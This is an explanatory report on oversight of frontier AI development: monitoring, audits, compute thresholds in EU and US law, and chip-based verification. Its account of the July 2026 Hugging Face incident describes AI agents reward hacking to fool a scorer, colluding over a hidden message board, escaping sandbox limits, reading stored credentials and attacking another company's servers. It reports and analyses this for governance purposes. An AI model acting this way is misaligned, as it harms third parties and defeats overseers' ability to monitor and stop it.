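# Oversight of Frontier AI Development: Monitoring, Auditing and Control of Training and Deployment, and Their Limits

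## What there is to oversee, and what oversight consists of

Oversight of frontier AI development means finding out what the most capable AI systems can do and are doing, and being able to stop or restrict them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers, the companies that train these models, do much of the checking themselves. Their security staff monitor the networks, safety teams run tests, and a board committee may review the results. Regulators, government institutes and independent evaluators check from outside. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens within firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that outsiders have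 mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. Much of a model's development and use therefore happens before outsiders test it or where they can't observe it.

### From chips to updates

Training a frontier model takes data and many thousands of specialised processors in large data centres. The concern is that someone could gather enough computing power to build a dangerous system without any public authority knowing. Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers can notice purchases and loads of that size, but they cannot tell from an invoice what the chips will compute. The training data may include material that teaches dangerous skills, or text that an attacker planted, and usually only the developer knows what it contains.

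In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model also develops skills that nobody specifically asked for. Engineers can watch the prediction error fall, but they can tell little from it about whether the model has learned to write malware. Pre-training can also introduce misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intends. For this reason, OpenAI promises in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 to strengthen its filtering of synthetic data (text that other models wrote) that could introduce such behaviour.

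Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, even if it was cheating. Researchers call this problem reward hacking. OpenAI's report gives an example in which a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but got hold of the original, copied it and collected the reward. The model also probed out-of-bounds parts of its environment at a rate that rose over that model family's training. OpenAI could in principle have watched this happen, because it keeps the transcripts, including the chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts). It measured the rise only in a retrospective review, partly because of the scale of training. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article relaying reporting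 by Fortune, describes tens of thousands of training exercises running at once, with other AI models doing much of the monitoring while people watch the scores rise.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Each checkpoint is a working model that someone can run, copy or steal, and an overseer who has tested one has not tested the others. Even the developer can lose track of which checkpoints are in use. By 23 July 2026, OpenAI's staff had reported that all workloads of one model family were shut down, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint of that family still in use.

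Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model in its research and operations, often starts well before release, and some models are never released. The model may write the company's code, handle its credentials and help build the next model. Mistakes or misbehaviour can damage the developer's own systems or, as happened in July, someone else's. OpenAI acknowledges that its research workloads often lack the safeguards it applies to customer products. Only some of a developer's employees can see this stage.

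After a model is released, millions of people can observe its answers, but only the developer sees the traffic as a whole, and misuse becomes the leading concern. The developer can also change the product without changing its name. Further training, new tools or a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation) can make last month's test results out of date. Users may notice a difference without being able to identify what changed.

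OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, pairs the later stages with different safeguards: containment in isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. Real development is less orderly, since a developer tests checkpoints while training continues and may use an unreleased model to train a released one. Even so, outsiders see most at the two ends of the sequence, the chips and the product, and least in the middle, where the model acquires its behaviour.

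### Monitoring, evaluation, audit, verification and control power

People use these words loosely, so a company that offers one kind of oversight can seem to have offered another. Suppose a developer runs a coding agent (a model that works through a task on its own, with tools) inside a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and claims that the agent cannot reach the public internet.

Monitoring is continuous or repeated observation of an activity, with alerts when something looks wrong. Here it would mean recording every connection the sandbox attempts and waking an engineer when one succeeds. How well this can work depends on the system's monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses that term for how well anyone can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended.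 AISI warns that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops. A monitor also covers only the places where someone has installed it.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. The developer could give the agent a hundred tasks that need a file from the internet and count how often it looks for a way out of its sandbox. The count holds for those tasks and that version of the model, but it does not show what the agent did in last night's run.

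In an audit, an independent party uses non-public evidence to check the developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. The auditor would compare the developer's written rule with the network settings, the logs and the tickets that engineers opened after past alerts, though she would still depend on the developer for the logs. She might discover that the alerts worked but nobody answered them, which neither the monitor nor the evaluation would reveal.

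Verification removes that dependence by establishing that a claim is true without anyone having to trust whoever made it. Sealed recorders, built by a neutral party and placed on every cable leaving the data centre, might verify a claim about the sandbox. Someone would still have to show that there are no other cables, which illustrates why verification is hard.

Control power is the authority and practical ability to stop, delay or restrict training or use. It does not produce knowledge. An engineer who can end a training run has this power, as does a court that can order the company to end the run, provided the company is able to comply. An auditor who can only publish her findings does not have it.

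### What would make oversight comprehensive

"Comprehensive" is an easy word to attach to any of these activities. It gets a testable meaning from four questions about an arrangement:

1. Which stages of the model's life does it cover?
2. What evidence do the overseers see?
3. How soon do they see it?
4. Who can act on it?

Oversight depends on what evidence overseers see, when they see it and what they can stop, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A regulator with full legal power to block a release can do nothing about a year of internal use if it first hears of the model when the developer announces it. Evaluators who read every transcript a month late can explain an accident but cannot prevent it. Evidence also varies widely in quality, from a company's published summary, through answers from the finished model, up to checkpoints, training data and the records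 of the monitoring systems. The best evidence is now starting to reach some outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists those last three among the things that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to show outside assessors. This access does not by itself mean that the assessors will see the evidence in time or be able to stop anything.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

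In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block such work in its products to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale, and a research model that a small number of OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release.

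*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set, and looked for a way to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it; OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made answers. Either way, the effort was pointless because, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain.

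Agents did real harm by running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taking full control of at least one, and downloading four private code repositories. OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together show who learned what, and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in research runs leave each other messages and reach the internet | One internal team at OpenAI, which observes instances of both |
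| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym and see the message board | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents hold administrator rights on an internal server, and take it offline | The leaders of the incident response, who do not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations | |
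| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects an intruder it cannot identify |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | OpenAI's responders, who see no link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence; OpenAI attributes the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
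| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

OpenAI therefore had some of the evidence about eight weeks before it understood the incident, and a specific alert two weeks before the attack. Its staff also had the power to intervene. They used a little of that power on 5 July, when they shut down and repaired the server, but the evaluations then resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI itself says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

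Part of the reason they did not is that the team that saw the messages in May and the leaders who handled the outage in July had different information. The way the incident was classified probably mattered too. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the affair primarily as a security issue and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A security team that finds a compromised server will secure it, but it takes other specialists to work out why hundreds of agents were cooperating without permission, and the alert did not bring them in.

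Monitoring coverage was also incomplete. OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents and much less on research runs, so the fullest record of the agents' plans went largely unread while they were making them. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, though the company now knows what to look for. Even with that alert, people might not have stopped the run. On 27 June a tool did raise an alarm, and the people who looked into it let the run continue. Once the attack began, there was little time to reconsider, because the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours.

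Hugging Face had the opposite difficulty. It detected the intrusion within days and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it could see only the effects of the attack. Its disclosure of 16 July left open whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one" (a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or one whose weights anyone can download). It did not mention the possibility that the attack came from a test inside a leading developer. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

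Nobody outside OpenAI was better placed to oversee the model. An internal research model has no users to complain about it and no launch for a regulator to review, and European rules may not cover it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. METR's investigators arrived on 29 July, after the breach, and OpenAI had defined the scope of their work. California sued on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and no court has yet tested its allegations.

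Even the discovery was partly luck. The alert of 19 July concerned agents that had moved on to OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face, but while following it up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the attribution might have had to wait for Hugging Face's investigators, who already had the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

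## Compute thresholds and reporting: deciding which training runs are watched

A regulator cannot examine every AI model, so it needs a rule for choosing the few that matter, preferably before anyone builds them. The main frontier AI laws use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A developer whose model exceeds a set number of FLOP takes on duties that other AI companies don't have.

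Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because a developer has to plan its use of chips before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out small companies and most universities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that outsiders can check how much hardware a developer used without seeing how its model works.

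Compute has also roughly tracked capability. The research group Epoch AI compared 231 language models and found that larger training runs produced models that were better at predicting text. Scores averaged over many tasks tend to rise with compute too, but the relationship is weaker, and compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task. A regulator can infer from a very large run that the model is probably among the strongest, but not that it has a particular skill, such as writing malware.

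### Counting the operations

During training, a model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so a model with N active parameters needs 2N operations. (Parameters are the model's weights, and some models use only part of theirs for any given token.) Working back through the model to find out how each weight should change takes about 4N more. With D tokens of training text, the total compute C is

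C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 10¹² active parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula ignores some operations, mainly those that grow with the length of each text, but this rarely changes the estimate much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed calculation does.

The developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieved, which is typically 20% to 60%. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format that developers commonly use for training. At 40% of that speed, about 35,000 H100s would finish the run above in 100 days. European guidelines allow estimates based on either the chips or the model's design, according to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025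 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*.

### What happens above the line

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training plans and safety-test results to the federal government | President Biden issued it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply from August 2025 |
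| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; further duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report at release and report incidents; larger companies also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, plus a statement of who owns and runs the company | Takes effect in January 2027 |

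Authorities learn of a model much earlier under the European rule than under the American ones. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer can be confident of this once it has allocated the chips and settled the design, between a few days and two weeks before pre-training starts. They recommend further reports when training ends and when the model is final, because the first notice comes before the model exists and can contain little about its risks.

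Crossing the EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities or is safe despite having them, as Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* explains. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

California and New York do not require developers to notify them of individual training runs. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ FLOP, but it does not have to publish anything about that model until the report at release. If the company only uses the model internally, the state receives only a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months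 or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. In a case like the July incident at OpenAI, a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late, and it would have contained only what the company had noticed.

New York will add a register of large frontier developers. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), these developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but does not list training runs. Both state laws could be short-lived, since in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

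### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues want developers to report two estimates, one from the 6ND formula and one from the hardware, so that regulators can compare them. Across 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is enough to matter near a threshold. If chip records for the run above pointed to 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁶, one estimate would be above the American line and the other below it. Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), which puts this run just over 10²⁶.

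Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the study treats a gap as evidence of a breach only if it exceeds a factor of about ten. A developer that declared half the compute it used would therefore be hard to catch this way. The regulator could make a third estimate from the data centre's electricity use. It could also investigate models whose test scores seem too high for their declared compute, although an honest developer with better methods would attract the same suspicion.

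Apart from the test scores, most of this evidence comes from the developer, and a developer that falsified its records consistently could pass. Cloud companies already record, for billing and maintenance, how many chips a customer had, how the chips were connected and for how long, which is enough to calculate an upper limit on the size of a run. But a customer could split the work between several clouds, and the check is less reliable when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same corporate group. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would also need help from other governments. The study suggests starting with a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers to confirm the figures.

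A related proposal would make cloud companies follow "know your customer" rules like those banks follow against money laundering. The cloud companies would have to establish who is buying large amounts of compute, who owns the buyer and what the compute is for. This could help reveal undeclared training runs, though finding them also calls for physical checks.

Executive Order 14110 called for a limited version of this, in which cloud companies would identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report them to the Secretary of Commerce. It also told companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of its peak speed, such a cluster could complete the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in five weeks. Both instructions lapsed when Trump revoked the order. The California and New York laws put their duties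 on developers, not cloud companies. In the EU, customer identification remains a proposal, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the authority to demand it.

### Training that the count handles badly

Reinforcement learning can turn an older model into a much more capable one. California and New York therefore add the compute from later training to the original total, so a model that started at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes a frontier model once later training adds more than 2 × 10²⁵. But the developer has to decide whether to count the compute used to generate the attempts that the model learns from, which can be most of the total. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and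 colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would have been of little use for training another model.

Even a complete count of compute can miss an important change if the extra training is small. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the training that follows pre-training, and got a disproportionate improvement in reasoning. In another case, researchers raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% with extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Those gains were on a narrow task, and small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones. But if developers relied mainly on improvements to existing models that took little compute, compute thresholds would stop working as an early warning. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, though in 2025 they saw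 no sign that it was happening.

It also matters who does the extra training. Suppose one company releases the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 3 × 10²⁵. The model's total is above the American threshold, but neither company has used that much compute itself. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", so the second company could argue that the law does not cover it. New York's law does not cover companies that only build products on other firms' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Cooley advises companies that retrain such models to check whether the law covers them. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning a model that the bill already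 covered, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

Distillation is a more direct way around the count. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the compute. If a student with 10¹¹ active parameters trains on 10¹³ tokens of output from the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model, its own training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table. New York's original law covered distilled models if the developer spent at least $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The amendments of March 2026 removed that clause.

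There are practical reasons to leave out the teacher's compute. It is hard to tell from a dataset whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for training models on preferences, drew on 17 models, and many of their makers have never disclosed how much compute they used. Erben and colleagues would exclude text that any developer could reuse, although the AI Act's preamble lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count. Excluding the teacher's compute makes the total possible to calculate, but a threshold may then miss a model that inherits dangerous skills from its teacher while using little compute itself.

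Developers gain little by splitting one model's training into many small runs, since the laws add up the compute that goes into the model. It is less clear how to count compute when a developer combines separately trained models. If a developer builds one model out of ten that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the total could be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component if the developer uses the ten as starting points for a new model, because the models' abilities do not add up the way their compute does. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, but they found no evidence that anyone was doing so. They also leave out failed experiments and abandoned versions, so the declared figure can be much smaller than the compute used for the whole project.

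Compute that a model uses after training usually doesn't count toward a training threshold. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and picks the best. The developer can also run many copies at once, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Whether a model meets the threshold doesn't depend on how many copies a company runs or what access it gives them.

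### A fixed line in a moving field

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute they need fell by a factor of three each year, a model as capable as the one in the example would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ FLOP after t years. That amount would fall below the American threshold after about two months, reach 4 × 10²⁵ after a year, and fall below the European threshold after about 2.3 years. The real rate is uncertain, because measuring it at the frontier would mean repeating very expensive training runs, and breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly.

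Training compute for notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models from companies that are scaling up. At the same time, abilities that once required a frontier-sized run become available below the threshold.

A regulator would have to lower its compute threshold as methods improve if it wanted to keep track of a particular dangerous ability, but raise it if it wanted to follow the frontier. Erben and colleagues favour following the frontier, and recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, and the higher figure is more than any regulator could examine closely.

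The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that neither the 10²⁵ nor the 10²⁶ threshold had a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues accept that smaller models will catch up, but reply that the Commission can designate such models individually. That is a reasonable answer for the EU if someone is watching models below the threshold. California's SB 53 provides no equivalent power, though the legislature acknowledged in it that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and might require another law.

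### Other ways to choose

A threshold could be set in dollars instead of operations. New York's original law and California's SB 1047 both used compute cost alongside 10²⁶ FLOP, with $100 million as the main figure. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. At that price, the 1.2 × 10²⁶ run costs $84 million, so it would exceed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold. Compute also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so progressively larger runs would fall below a fixed dollar threshold. If the law also counted salaries and failed experiments, companies would have more to dispute.

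Another option is to regulate the developer as a whole, so that a company that met the test would owe duties for all its advanced models, including distilled and unreleased ones. The $500 million revenue test in the two state laws is narrower, because it applies only to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Revenue is easier to check than compute, but it is a poor measure of what a company can build. A new company could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before selling anything, and it would avoid the heavier duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

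Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does. A companion study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from a varied set of benchmarks into a small number of measures, which could identify highly capable models even when they fall below a compute threshold. But these tests require a trained model, so they cannot replace a notice given before training starts. The results also depend on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities, and a developer could train or prompt its model to do badly.

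Regulators could also keep compute as the measure and revise the threshold regularly. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by January 2027. It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that. Only the legislature can change the threshold, however. Erben and colleagues would prefer a permanent expert body that watches the field continuously and reviews the threshold twice a year. At the recent rate of growth, the compute used in the largest runs would still roughly double in the six months between reviews. Frequent changes also make it harder for developers to plan, since a run can take months and the rules might change before it ends. A leading developer could also influence the next threshold by choosing what to disclose about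 its own runs, and when.

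## Verifying training without trusting the developer: chips, data centres and hardware checks

Most evidence for a declared compute figure comes from the developer, so to verify it, a regulator needs evidence the developer can't easily fake. Chips are the best candidate because thousands of them are much harder to hide than code or data, and they come from a few factories.

A verifier may want to establish three different claims:

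- Every owner of a large stock of chips has declared it.
- A declared cluster (a group of connected chips) is not running a forbidden training run.
- A declared training run followed the agreed rules, such as a limit on its size or a ban on certain data.

Inspectors can establish one of these without learning anything about the others. They may count every chip in a building without learning what the chips compute, or check one cluster thoroughly while another runs at a site they don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, similarly separates declared from undeclared uses of compute. Like most research in this field, it is about treaties between rival states, and a state may spend billions on cheating. A national regulator has an easier task with a company, because it can demand records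 and a court can punish false ones.

Suppose a forbidden training run requires 10²⁶ FLOP and uses chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. In 90 days, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. If the developer took a year, it would need only about 8,000.

### Looking for data centres from outside

Satellite images and electricity data are the least intrusive evidence, because a verifier can often get them without the developer's cooperation. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 32,000 of them need about 22 megawatts, plus more for cooling and other equipment. A power connection of that size is hard to hide, and so is the construction of the building. But many factories and ordinary data centres use as much power. In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) study, *Mechanisms to Verify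 International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, or even reliably distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. They suggest that a search for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but the example run would fit into a smaller site.

A developer could also divide the run between several sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Verifiers would then have to watch small sites as well as large ones. Outside observation still helps them check declarations. If satellite images show a large new building with its own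 substation, and the building is not on the country's list of data centres, inspectors can ask about it.

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and those factories depend on specialised machines that few companies can build. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an international directory that would link each chip's serial number to an owner from the time it leaves the supply chain. If chips disappeared on the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible for them. Owners would report every sale and every broken chip.

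This would work best for chips not yet made. Millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of who has them. Some probably belong to owners who would not declare them. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report from May 2026, cites a senator's office as saying at least eight Chinese smuggling networks had each made transactions of more than $100 million. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 chips, enough for the example run.

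A new directory could therefore record future production accurately and still miss a stock of existing chips large enough to matter. Older chips lose importance as faster ones replace them, but that takes years. Until then, a verifier would need owners to declare the chips they have, and intelligence services or whistleblowers to reveal any that owners left out.

### Counting and inspecting

Inspectors can visit the declared data centres, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the directory and look for signs of tampering. They can also install cameras and watch the exits, so that chips don't leave between visits. Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia set a precedent for this kind of access. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of Scher and Thiergart's study published in March 2026, judges that governments could start such inspections almost immediately, but they lack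 permission to enter.

Inspectors can detect violations by examining a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose that 1% of the chips on a list are in violation, because someone has moved them, tampered with them or used them in a forbidden run. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all in order is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation, almost regardless of how long the list is.

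The calculation fails if the sample is not random. If 100 buildings hold equal numbers of chips and all the violations are in one of them, inspectors who pick one building and examine 300 chips there have a 1% chance of finding anything. If the developer chooses the chips, or learns early enough which ones the inspectors want, the chance may be zero. A random sample from a list also cannot reveal chips that are not on the list.

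Inspectors must also be able to recognise a violation. If only half of the offending chips carry any evidence, the probability of finding one in a sample of 300 drops to 78%, and inspectors need about 600 chips to get back to 95%. Checking a serial number confirms that a chip is where it should be, but not what it has been used for.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A location check could replace some of the visits. A server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may have caused the delay. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, though not to a particular building.

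The server must also verify that the right chip replied, so the chip signs its answer with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracts the key can have another machine answer from the permitted place while the chip works elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected it against a government with physical access to the chip. They estimate that location checks good enough for a treaty would take two to four years to develop.

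US lawmakers want to use location checks to combat chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to add the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

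The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the tracking requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. At the end of that month, though, it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that this software can track the location of processors for US government audits.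 This shows that tracking is possible when the owner cooperates, but not that it would work against an owner who controls the machine and wants to deceive the software.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to signals from chips at all. According to Newsroom America, the bill also allows inspections of facilities or attestations by companies, and a verifier would have to trust those attestations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, points out that the version passed by a House committee in March called for "periodic" audits. Periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to move things. The same version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The Act concerns exported chips, so it would not help anyone find an undeclared cluster inside the United States,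 and knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it computes.

### "This cluster only serves users"

A developer might admit to owning 32,000 chips and say it uses them only to answer customers' questions by running a finished model, which is called inference. Most chips that do inference can also train models, and both tasks use the same basic arithmetic, so an inspector cannot tell by looking at the hardware which one the developer is doing.

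Training and inference differ most clearly in how much the chips communicate. In training, thousands of chips have to share the changes each computes for the model's weights. In inference, a group of dozens or a few hundred chips can answer a question without communicating with the rest, and only text has to go in and out. For example, a group that produces 100,000 tokens per second, at four bytes each, sends 0.4 megabytes per second. At that rate, sending one full set of changes for a model with 10¹² weights, at two bytes each (two million megabytes), would take 58 days, and training requires thousands of such exchanges.

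A verifier could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could enforce this with existing network equipment and cameras, without seeing any code. They regard it as one of the more promising options if governments need verification soon. However, a limit tight enough to prevent training might also prevent honest developers from running services that handle images or video. Better methods of distributed training, which need less communication, could make the limit useless.

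Power use is a weaker clue. Training and inference load the chips differently, but a developer could make training look like inference by running it perhaps 20% slower. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code once and record how much power and network capacity it uses. After that, they would monitor only those measurements and come back if the pattern changed. The inspectors would need to be sure they had seen the real code the first time, and they would have to return whenever the developer changed its software substantially.

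A network tap, a device that copies or records the traffic passing through a cable, collects more detailed evidence. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a design for rival states, explains how taps could do this without revealing the developer's secrets. Each tap turns the traffic into hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data, and sends only these to the verifier. A hash doesn't reveal the data, but even a small change in the data would produce a different hash. The developer keeps the original traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer must feed the matching data into isolated computers. These give only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether an approved model produced a particular text.

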